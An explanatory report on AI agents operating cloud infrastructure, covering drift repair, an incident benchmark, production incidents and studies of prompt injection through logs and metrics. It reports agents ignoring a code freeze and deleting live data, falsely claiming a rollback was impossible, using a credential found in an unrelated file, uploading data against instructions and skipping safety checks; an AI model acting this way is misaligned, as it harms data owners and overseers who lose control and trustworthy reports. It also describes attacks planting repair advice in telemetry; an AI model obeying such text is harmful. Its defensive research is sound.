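Other people's changes can mislead an agent long after they happen. When people change the cloud directly instead of editing its Terraform file, the two no longer match, which is called drift. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass the file to fix an outage quickly, try out settings, or turn on extra logging while debugging. *RIVA* describes how drift can also be present from the start, when a provider creates a resource with a missing or wrong attribute and reports no error.

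Terraform treats its configuration file as correct, so its next run reverses changes made directly to the infrastructure. An agent that repairs systems through the command line can therefore cause a later outage. If it raises a DynamoDB table's write capacity during an incident and nobody updates the file, a routine Terraform run days later may lower the capacity again. This mismatch between the file and the infrastructure, called drift, also misleads diagnosis, because an agent that relies on the file is working from outdated information. Terraform also can't detect resources created outside it.

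Yang and colleagues built an agent called NSync that updates the file to match the cloud. It finds the direct changes in AWS's log of control-plane requests, which covers every interface. NSync works in four steps:

1. It drops the requests that only read data and keeps just the final success from each series of retries.
2. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
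3. NSync cancels out temporary changes, such as attaching a disk and then detaching it, so that only lasting ones remain.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files, compares them with the cloud through a read-only report of the remaining differences, reviews its own edits and repeats until the differences are gone. It also keeps notes for later repairs of the same project.

The agent can't test its edits by running them, because that would change the live system.

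The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the changes from AWS's operating guides. An edit counted as correct only if Terraform then had no changes left to make, except for registering resources created outside it. NSync and the general agent it was compared with both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

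| | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The paper's 97% success rate allows NSync three attempts, and somebody has to recognise the correct one. A company that let NSync edit its files unattended should expect closer to 80%, or one wrong edit in five. A current model would probably do better.

NSync also treats every change it finds as one to keep. Some drift is a mistake that an engineer would want to reverse, or a temporary setting that somebody forgot to remove. NSync would write these changes into the file too, and Yang and colleagues leave distinguishing them from intended changes to future work.

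### There is more evidence than the model can read

The general agent in that comparison failed largely because it relied on Terraform's own preview of changes, which is long and lists many irrelevant details. The preview overflowed the model's context, so the software replaced older text with a summary that left out useful facts. The agent then sometimes concluded that it could fix the drift by applying the old file, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to record.

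Incident data causes the same problem on a larger scale. In *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*, Microsoft employee sanchitmehta (2025) describes an internal log table with about 3,000 columns. Fewer than ten entries came to more than 200,000 tokens, which filled the context and ended the investigation with an error. Quality falls well before the context is full, because models overlook material in the middle of a long text and stop following some instructions.

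Microsoft now saves large results to a file, which the agent can search and filter without reading it all. For metrics, the agent writes a short program to do the calculation and reads only the answer. According to sanchitmehta, metrics analysis had been the agent's largest source of tool failures, and this change eliminated those failures. Microsoft also summarizes the history of long investigations to make room, but a summary can lose a detail that matters later, as happened with the general agent.

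### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon*, released in September 2026, tests what happens when incidents keep arriving. It puts an agent in charge of a live application and injects about 60 faults over an hour, at an increasing rate, then adds no new ones for half an hour. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. Some faults are code changes that passed their automated tests, so the fix may be to roll back to the previous version.

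Nobody tells the agent that a fault has begun. The benchmark calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. The agent receives all the alerts so far, along with any notes it saved earlier, and has 19 tools for reading telemetry, reporting incidents and making repairs. Because faults overlap, it is hard to work out which alerts belong together. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

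The score covers three stages of handling each fault. Let *a* be 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* be 1 if it named the right service and the right cause, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. The fault earns (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3, and the score is the average over all faults, times 100. Even one attempt at a forbidden operation halves the score.

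A later stage counts only if the agent also completed the earlier ones. If there are four faults and an agent fully handles one, only links the alerts of another and misses two, it scores 100 × (1 + ⅓)/4, or 33.3. An agent can therefore score fairly well without repairing anything. One agent, ORBIT, linked 76.8% of faults to incidents, never tried a repair and scored 25.6.

The researchers ran nine methods with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a tenth with no language model. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Kimi and the second is for Luna.

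| Method | How it works | Score out of 100 | Faults repaired | Degradation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group alerts, a model plans repairs | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% | 92% / 85% |
| Runbook | Fixed rules only | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111% |
| COCA | Diagnosis method with a simple repair step | 19.6 / 28.0 | 2.3% / 1.1% | 132% / 88% |
| ORBIT | Agent that saves its state between calls | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0% / 0% | 93% / 99% |
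| ReAct | Agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0% | 87% / 101% |
| RAG | One model call on selected telemetry | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0% / 0% | 151% / 94% |
| OpsMem | Diagnosis method with a simple repair step | 19.8 / 21.0 | 0% / 0% | 124% / 77% |
| Codex | General coding agent | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% | 132% / 86% |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0% / 0% | 103% / 81% |
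| OpenSRE | Open-source SRE agent | 3.7 / 8.3 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 93% |

Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3, and the runbook came second without using a language model. The runbook groups alerts by the service they name and looks up the action in a fixed table, for example rolling back if requests fail or restarting if a pod crashes. Keep-agent also uses ordinary code with fixed rules to group alerts. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults, and only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times.

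The degradation level is the number of requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, divided by the number in a run with the same faults but no intervention. A level above 100% means that users were worse off than if nobody had intervened. This happened with the runbook, with five methods using Kimi (RAG, COCA, Codex, OpsMem and Claude Code) and, very slightly, with ReAct using Luna. The worst was RAG, at 150.5%.

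These levels are less certain than they look, because the researchers compared each run with a single recording of the untouched system. ORBIT never acted and should have scored 100%, but it scored 93% with one model and 99% with the other. OpsMem with Kimi took only five actions in three runs, yet its level was 124%. Much of the variation may therefore be due to chance. RAG's 151% is harder to attribute to chance, because RAG took 68 actions and 47% of them hit services with no active fault. But Keep-agent acted about as often, with a similar share of actions on such services, and its users did slightly better than with no action.

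No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but only three operations were forbidden: reading a secret, deleting a whole namespace (a named section of the cluster) and editing the benchmark's rules. Some agents often acted on the wrong services. ReAct had 35% of its actions with Luna, and 22% with Kimi, fall outside the services the incident could have affected.

### A right diagnosis can still come too late

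Most of the agents that tried repairs usually chose the right service but applied the wrong remedy. Two runs with the same type of fault show how much time this wastes. In both, a deployment had a bad image tag, the label that specifies which version of a program Kubernetes should run. The correct remedy was to roll back to the previous version.

In Online Boutique, an online shop, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the right alerts, identified the service and the cause, and rolled back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark would have removed the fault.

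In another shop, Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the affected service. It first made two configuration changes that didn't help, then tried a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It didn't start the rollback until minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback took effect, so Claude Code got no credit for the repair.

In a real outage, nobody would have removed the fault, and the late rollback would probably have worked. The time limit therefore partly explains the low repair rates. For the methods that repaired anything, the median repair took between 7 and 13 minutes, and many faults lasted less than that.

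The load is also deliberately extreme, since few companies have 60 faults in an hour. In shorter runs with five faults, all of which stayed until the end, ReAct with Kimi repaired 50% of them. With ten faults it repaired 18%, and in the full marathon 0.6%. Its success at linking alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The shorter runs differed in other ways, including how long the agent had for each fault, so the researchers don't attribute the whole decline to the number of faults.

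The researchers also chose cheap models, because real operations teams face large volumes of alerts, and each run cost less than $8. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which lead Incident-Arena and would probably score higher. A single run is also weak evidence of how well an agent performs in general. ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on the same application under three different schedules of faults.

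## What damage have agents done in production?

The agents in SRE-Marathon could only harm test copies of online shops. In production, agents have deleted live databases, and one reportedly interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours. Most of these were coding agents that had or found credentials for a live system. There is much less public evidence about agents built to operate infrastructure, and almost all of it comes from Microsoft.

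### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent was doing ordinary development work, but it could also change the database that held the live records. SaaStr later called this its biggest problem and admitted that it had never expected the preview and development versions to share a database. Replit confirmed in a blog post, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data.

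Lemkin had ordered a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands on the live data. Fortune (2025) reported that this deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback did work, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit could restore.

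The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced them by blocking changes to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did.

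### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

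Nobody had given the agent a credential for that, but it searched and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway didn't warn him that the token could also delete production data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says the agent used a long-lived Railway token from the customer's machine, and adds that the token had access to everything in the account.

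Some later accounts of the PocketOS deletion contain errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes an AWS key and a separate deletion of the backups, but PocketOS and Railway both describe a Railway token and a single request. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but another company made Cursor and Anthropic supplied only the model.

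Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. Crane is partly right, because these limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it allows there. Still, a token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion.

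The request, `volumeDelete`, took nine seconds and required no confirmation. A volume deleted in Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's support staff already knew about this difference. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same request, as antjanlaban (2026) recounts in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

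PocketOS lost its database and the backups stored with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

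Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion, according to Mallett. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also describes the data as restored, "apparently in full". Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of disasters, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovery relied on them. The remaining damage was the disrupted weekend and the repair work.

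Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match what led to the action. The confession also cites a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted covers git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had called Railway's API.

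A written rule was the weakest protection available. PocketOS lacked a token limited to its intended task, and Railway's API lacked a delay before deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, emptied a live database with a command that sounds harmless. The account comes from a single developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) summarised in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. The agent was connected directly to the site's live database and was allowed to run commands and fix problems in its structure on its own.

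The agent was using Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. Prisma can check what a set of migrations produces by replaying them in a "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

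The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't contain them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other copies held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild and refill the site.

A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would not have blocked this command. A separate test database, or a login with read-only access to the live one, would have prevented the loss.

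### The wrong Terraform state file

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. The agent was doing infrastructure work, so this case is closer to cloud operations than the other three. Engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev had asked the agent to move a different website to AWS. He had put the site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised keeping the two apart. The agent could therefore change the infrastructure of both sites, and it ran Terraform commands without waiting for Grigorev to review each plan.

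Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was deleting the duplicates through the AWS command line, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder to help it tell them from the originals. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler than the command line. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command.

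With the old state file in place, the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and servers, not just the duplicates Grigorev wanted to remove. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Production was lost because the agent swapped the state file and nobody read the list of resources that Terraform was about to destroy. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone created only duplicates.

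To get a quick answer, Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the AWS bill. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in the web console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev hadn't turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database, and no person reviewed the plan. Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating these commands, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands by hand.

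### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's incidents are harder to reconstruct because the company disputes much of the press coverage. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?*, cited four people familiar with an outage in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that shows customers their AWS costs. According to The Stack, an Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

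Amazon confirms that the cost service was interrupted in one of its 39 regions, but attributes this to user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people to push changes, but here it had its operator's permissions.

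Amazon reports no data loss and no customer inquiries. It hasn't explained how it restored the service, but it now requires peer review for production access.

The two accounts are compatible. The broad role explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

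In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*.

Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If both accounts are accurate, they describe the same outage, in which the tool only gave advice and a person made the change. The larger outage on 5 March, which reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, would then not have involved AI.

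Amazon's internal documents also describe weak controls on changes in general. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this reference was removed before the meeting. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a description of changes that spread too widely because control planes lacked suitable safeguards. In some cases, a rule requiring two people to authorize a change was missing or bypassed.

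Amazon responded with 90 days of stricter reviews, more documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical retail systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements specifically for engineers who use AI tools. That denial is consistent with the reported rules, which cover critical changes to those systems whether or not an engineer used AI.

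### Inside Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has published several failures of Azure SRE Agent, which it built for operations work. In the most relevant one, which Microsoft sums up as "Right authority, wrong action," the agent deallocated a virtual machine after running only three of its five safety checks.

In that case, nothing outside the agent required all five checks to pass before the action ran, and the agent used a path that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft gives no date for the incident and reports no loss or recovery. An engineer can normally start a deallocated machine again, so the harm depends on what the machine was doing at the time.

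In another case, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The network did not block the upload, even though the agent's instructions prohibited it. Microsoft was using a test image, so no customer lost anything. With a real alert, the agent could have sent customer data to an unvetted company, and Microsoft would have had no way to retrieve it.

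The saved secret was a credential that somebody had mistakenly stored in a customer's code repository. The agent had legitimate access to the repository and found the credential during an investigation. It repeated the credential in its summary and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. The credential was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing passwords. Microsoft had no filter at that point to remove secrets before the model read them.

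In an early test, the agent also acquired a credential for itself instead of using the one its surrounding software was supposed to provide. Microsoft says none of these failures involved an attacker, and it has since moved its main controls to places the agent can't reach.

### Wrong judgement and excessive access

Each deletion or shutdown involved a bad decision, but in several cases the agent also had access its task didn't require. To separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the extra access, suppose each agent had made the same decision with only the access it needed.

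| Case | The agent's work | Would narrower access have prevented the harm? | Data permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Developing an application | Yes, a development database was enough | None reported |
| PocketOS | A task in staging | Yes, it needed no access to production | None, according to Railway |
| Personal website | Changing pages and database structure | Yes, it could have used a test database | Some |
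| DataTalks.Club | Moving a website to AWS | Yes, if the two sites had been kept in separate accounts | None reported |
| Kiro | Reportedly fixing an issue in production | Amazon's account implies yes, but the exact task isn't public | None reported |
| Azure virtual machine | Deallocating machines after checks | No, the task required this access | None reported |

Narrower access would probably have prevented most of these losses. It would help less with an agent whose job is to restart, resize and deallocate production machines, because that agent needs permission to do those things. The Azure case is therefore a better guide to the risk from operations agents than the database deletions, even though it did less visible damage. An operations agent with suitable permissions still needs some check on whether a particular action is right at that moment.

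### What incident reports can't show

Cyera, which sells data security software, has tried to count such incidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of which caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

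Halamish and Tokarev's figures are not fully consistent. They first define the 188 incidents as cases of harm without an attacker, but later as cases that involved companies' production environments. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344.

The count also includes stalled robotaxis, trading agents that lost money and a deleted Windows drive, and only some of its cases concern cloud infrastructure. According to the summary of PocketOS, some data was permanently lost, which contradicts Railway's account. The 188 cases are therefore leads to check rather than a measure of damage to cloud systems. The 65 incidents classed as deletion or destroyed code are more relevant, and Halamish and Tokarev say coding agents caused most of them.

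Even a complete count of accidents wouldn't show how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many actions they took without harm. If agents carried out 100,000 deletions in that period, 65 harmful ones would be about one in 1,500, but if they carried out 100 million, it would be about one in 1.5 million. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use could increase the number of accidents even if each action became safer.

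There is no fair comparison with damage done by people either, because press reports overrepresent incidents involving agents. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same request. That customer's post on a support forum doesn't mention an agent and received one reply, while the PocketOS deletion made international news.

Companies also choose what to disclose. AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack, and Amazon hasn't released its internal post-mortem on the Kiro outage. Halamish and Tokarev expect that many companies never report leaked secrets or excessive permissions, especially if they fix the problem quickly. Microsoft's incidents are public only because its engineers decided to write about them.

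Many reports also rest on the account of one party, who may be angry, embarrassed or facing a lawsuit. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway had its reputation to protect, but they agree on the token and the request, so those facts are fairly solid. No second party has confirmed the account of the Claude Opus 5 case.

Early reports of damage can also persist after later reports correct them. The OECD's automatically generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the database.

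Surveys do not depend on news coverage, but they also do not measure how often an agent's action causes harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the vendor Token Security. About two thirds of organisations reported a security incident related to AI agents in the past year, but this figure counts an organisation with one minor incident the same as one with fifty serious ones.

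## Can false logs and metrics push an agent into harmful actions?

None of the accidents described so far involved an attacker, but outsiders can also influence an agent that acts on telemetry, because they write some of the text it reads. In tests, researchers have led agents to propose harmful repairs just by sending requests to an application's public website.

### Strangers write part of the log

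When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server usually records the requested address and often the browser's name. A failed login may leave the attempted username in the log. Engineers need these details to trace errors, but the visitor chooses them and can enter a whole sentence in place of a username. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider that records requests faithfully, as it should, passes this text to every program that reads the log.

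A human engineer would be suspicious of repair advice in a username field. A language model, however, receives the log in the same context as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Placing text in data to change the behavior of a model that reads it is called prompt injection.

Metrics are harder to use this way because they are mostly numbers, but an outsider can still change them, for example by requesting missing pages many times to raise the error rate. The agent then sees an accurate metric and finds a false explanation for it in the logs.

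In December 2024, the security company Tenable found that Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, followed instructions planted in log entries. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could use this to show the customer a phishing link and potentially to misuse other services connected to the assistant. By March 2025, Google had stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. This blocks the phishing link, but Tenable describes no change that would keep planted text from reaching the model.

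### What the attacker can and cannot reach

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., USENIX Security 2026) is the most thorough study of such attacks. The attacker in the study is an outsider who can use only the application's public pages and interfaces. The attacker can't alter old records or change how the application writes its logs, and doesn't know which model the agent uses, which inputs end up in the telemetry or whether a person reviews the agent's proposals.

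The attacker wants the agent to choose a repair that weakens the system, such as installing software with a known security hole. This works only if the agent starts an investigation and reads the planted text. The attacker's failed requests can set off an alert that starts the agent, and some agents also inspect the system on a schedule.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't expect such an attack. They also tested agents protected by general-purpose detectors of prompt injection.

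### The attack succeeded in 90% of trials

The researchers used two agents from AIOpsLab: a ReAct agent (the type SRE-Marathon also tested) and Flash, which supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Each ran with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. In each trial, the attacker aimed to add an untrusted source of software, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. Five runs of each combination gave 180 trials.

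A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's aim, so the results measure the agents' decisions, not completed break-ins. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each repair matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All trials | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
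| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The attack succeeded at similar rates against both agents, 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash. The hotel service was the hardest target because outsiders could insert text only into the URLs recorded in its traces, where encoding garbled much of it. When the agent ran on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

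Ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, all failed, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. In about half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. The successful attacks offered a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair, so an agent that accepted them was still doing its assigned job, but using false evidence.

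The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and added it to its report. An engineer reviewing that report would see a correct detail alongside the false cause.

### General detectors missed the planted text

Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15% of it. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

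*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reported similar results for 32 malicious texts in cloud logs. Microsoft's detector caught one and Google's Model Armor caught none. Both detected the same texts outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages apparently made the texts look routine.

### Newer models resist better, but not completely

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models, some of them newer. Each agent had tools for reading logs and running commands, but the software intercepted every command, so none ran. Dangerous commands in the table are those that matched a list of risky patterns, such as deletions or permission changes. The last column covers ten logs without planted text.

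| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

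Sonnet never tried the planted command, but it tried a different dangerous command in 19.4% of trials, which it didn't do on harmless logs. The planted text therefore probably affected Sonnet's investigation, even though Sonnet often recognised the attack. The planted command accounts for more than half of Opus's 15.6%. The rest may have little to do with the attack, because Opus also tried dangerous commands in 18% of trials on harmless logs.

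Llama's 44% on harmless logs shows a problem that doesn't require an attacker. An agent that treats any command in a log as an instruction is unsafe even when the log is accurate. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat them.

Telling the agent to investigate but not run fixes reduced attempts to run the planted command to below 2% of trials for every model except Llama, which still tried it in 30%. This instruction is useful for an agent that only diagnoses problems, but an agent whose job includes repairs can't work under it.

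Shah didn't test the models that now lead Incident-Arena. The most recent evidence comes from Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents. In August 2026, it demonstrated an attack through the logs of a Cloudflare firewall, which record the text of blocked requests. As Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The agent changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic, and reported the problem as solved.

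Tenet also says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%). It is probably too high, because a company is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads data from these services and can act on it.

In earlier work, Tenet planted false error reports in Sentry, a tool that developers use to track crashes. It reported an 85% success rate in getting coding agents to run its code, even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Tenet benefits from alarming results, but the agents in its demonstrations carried out the actions, whereas Pasquini and colleagues measured the actions that agents proposed.

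### AIOpsShield removes what outsiders wrote

General detectors try to judge whether a text is malicious. AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, instead removes text that an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks suspicious. It prepares for this before the agent goes into service:

1. It lists the places where the application accepts input from outside, and engineers add any it has missed.
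2. It sends test requests with a unique, harmless marker in each input field.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. An outsider could write text wherever the marker appears.
4. It builds a template for each affected type of entry, with the marked fields labelled as untrusted. For loosely formatted logs, a language model writes the template and software tests it. The researchers recommend that a person check it too.

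Untrusted fields typically include usernames, requested URLs, browser names and the URL of the page a visitor came from. Timestamps and error codes that the application generates itself stay trusted.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted values with neutral names such as `User#12`. The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still link hundreds of errors to one user. The original entries stay in storage for human engineers.

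The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. But this test favours the defence, because AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same software that the attack uses to reach them. An attacker who found a field that this software misses might still succeed.

To test whether AIOpsShield makes the agent less successful when there is no attack, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 AIOpsLab tasks. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it. A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test is small. The tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions. Neither fault depends on what visitors type.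 If an unusual character in a product name crashed the shop, AIOpsShield might hide the text that explained the crash.

### Attackers that AIOpsShield does not stop

AIOpsShield can't protect an agent from text that arrives outside the telemetry, so an attacker who can alter the agent's documentation, tools or other software can still mislead the agent. Shah cites a 2025 case in which somebody altered an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, to include instructions to delete cloud resources.

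The defence can also fail if the application writes logs with no regular structure. The defence depends on engineers knowing every type of entry before deployment, but a new release can add entries that no template covers. Companies that release code daily would have to repeat the setup just as often.

It also doesn't change the error counts, so an outsider can still flood the site with failed requests, set off an alert and perhaps cause an unnecessary restart. Pasquini and colleagues tested only whether agents chose the attacker's repair, so it isn't clear how often agents would take some other unnecessary action.

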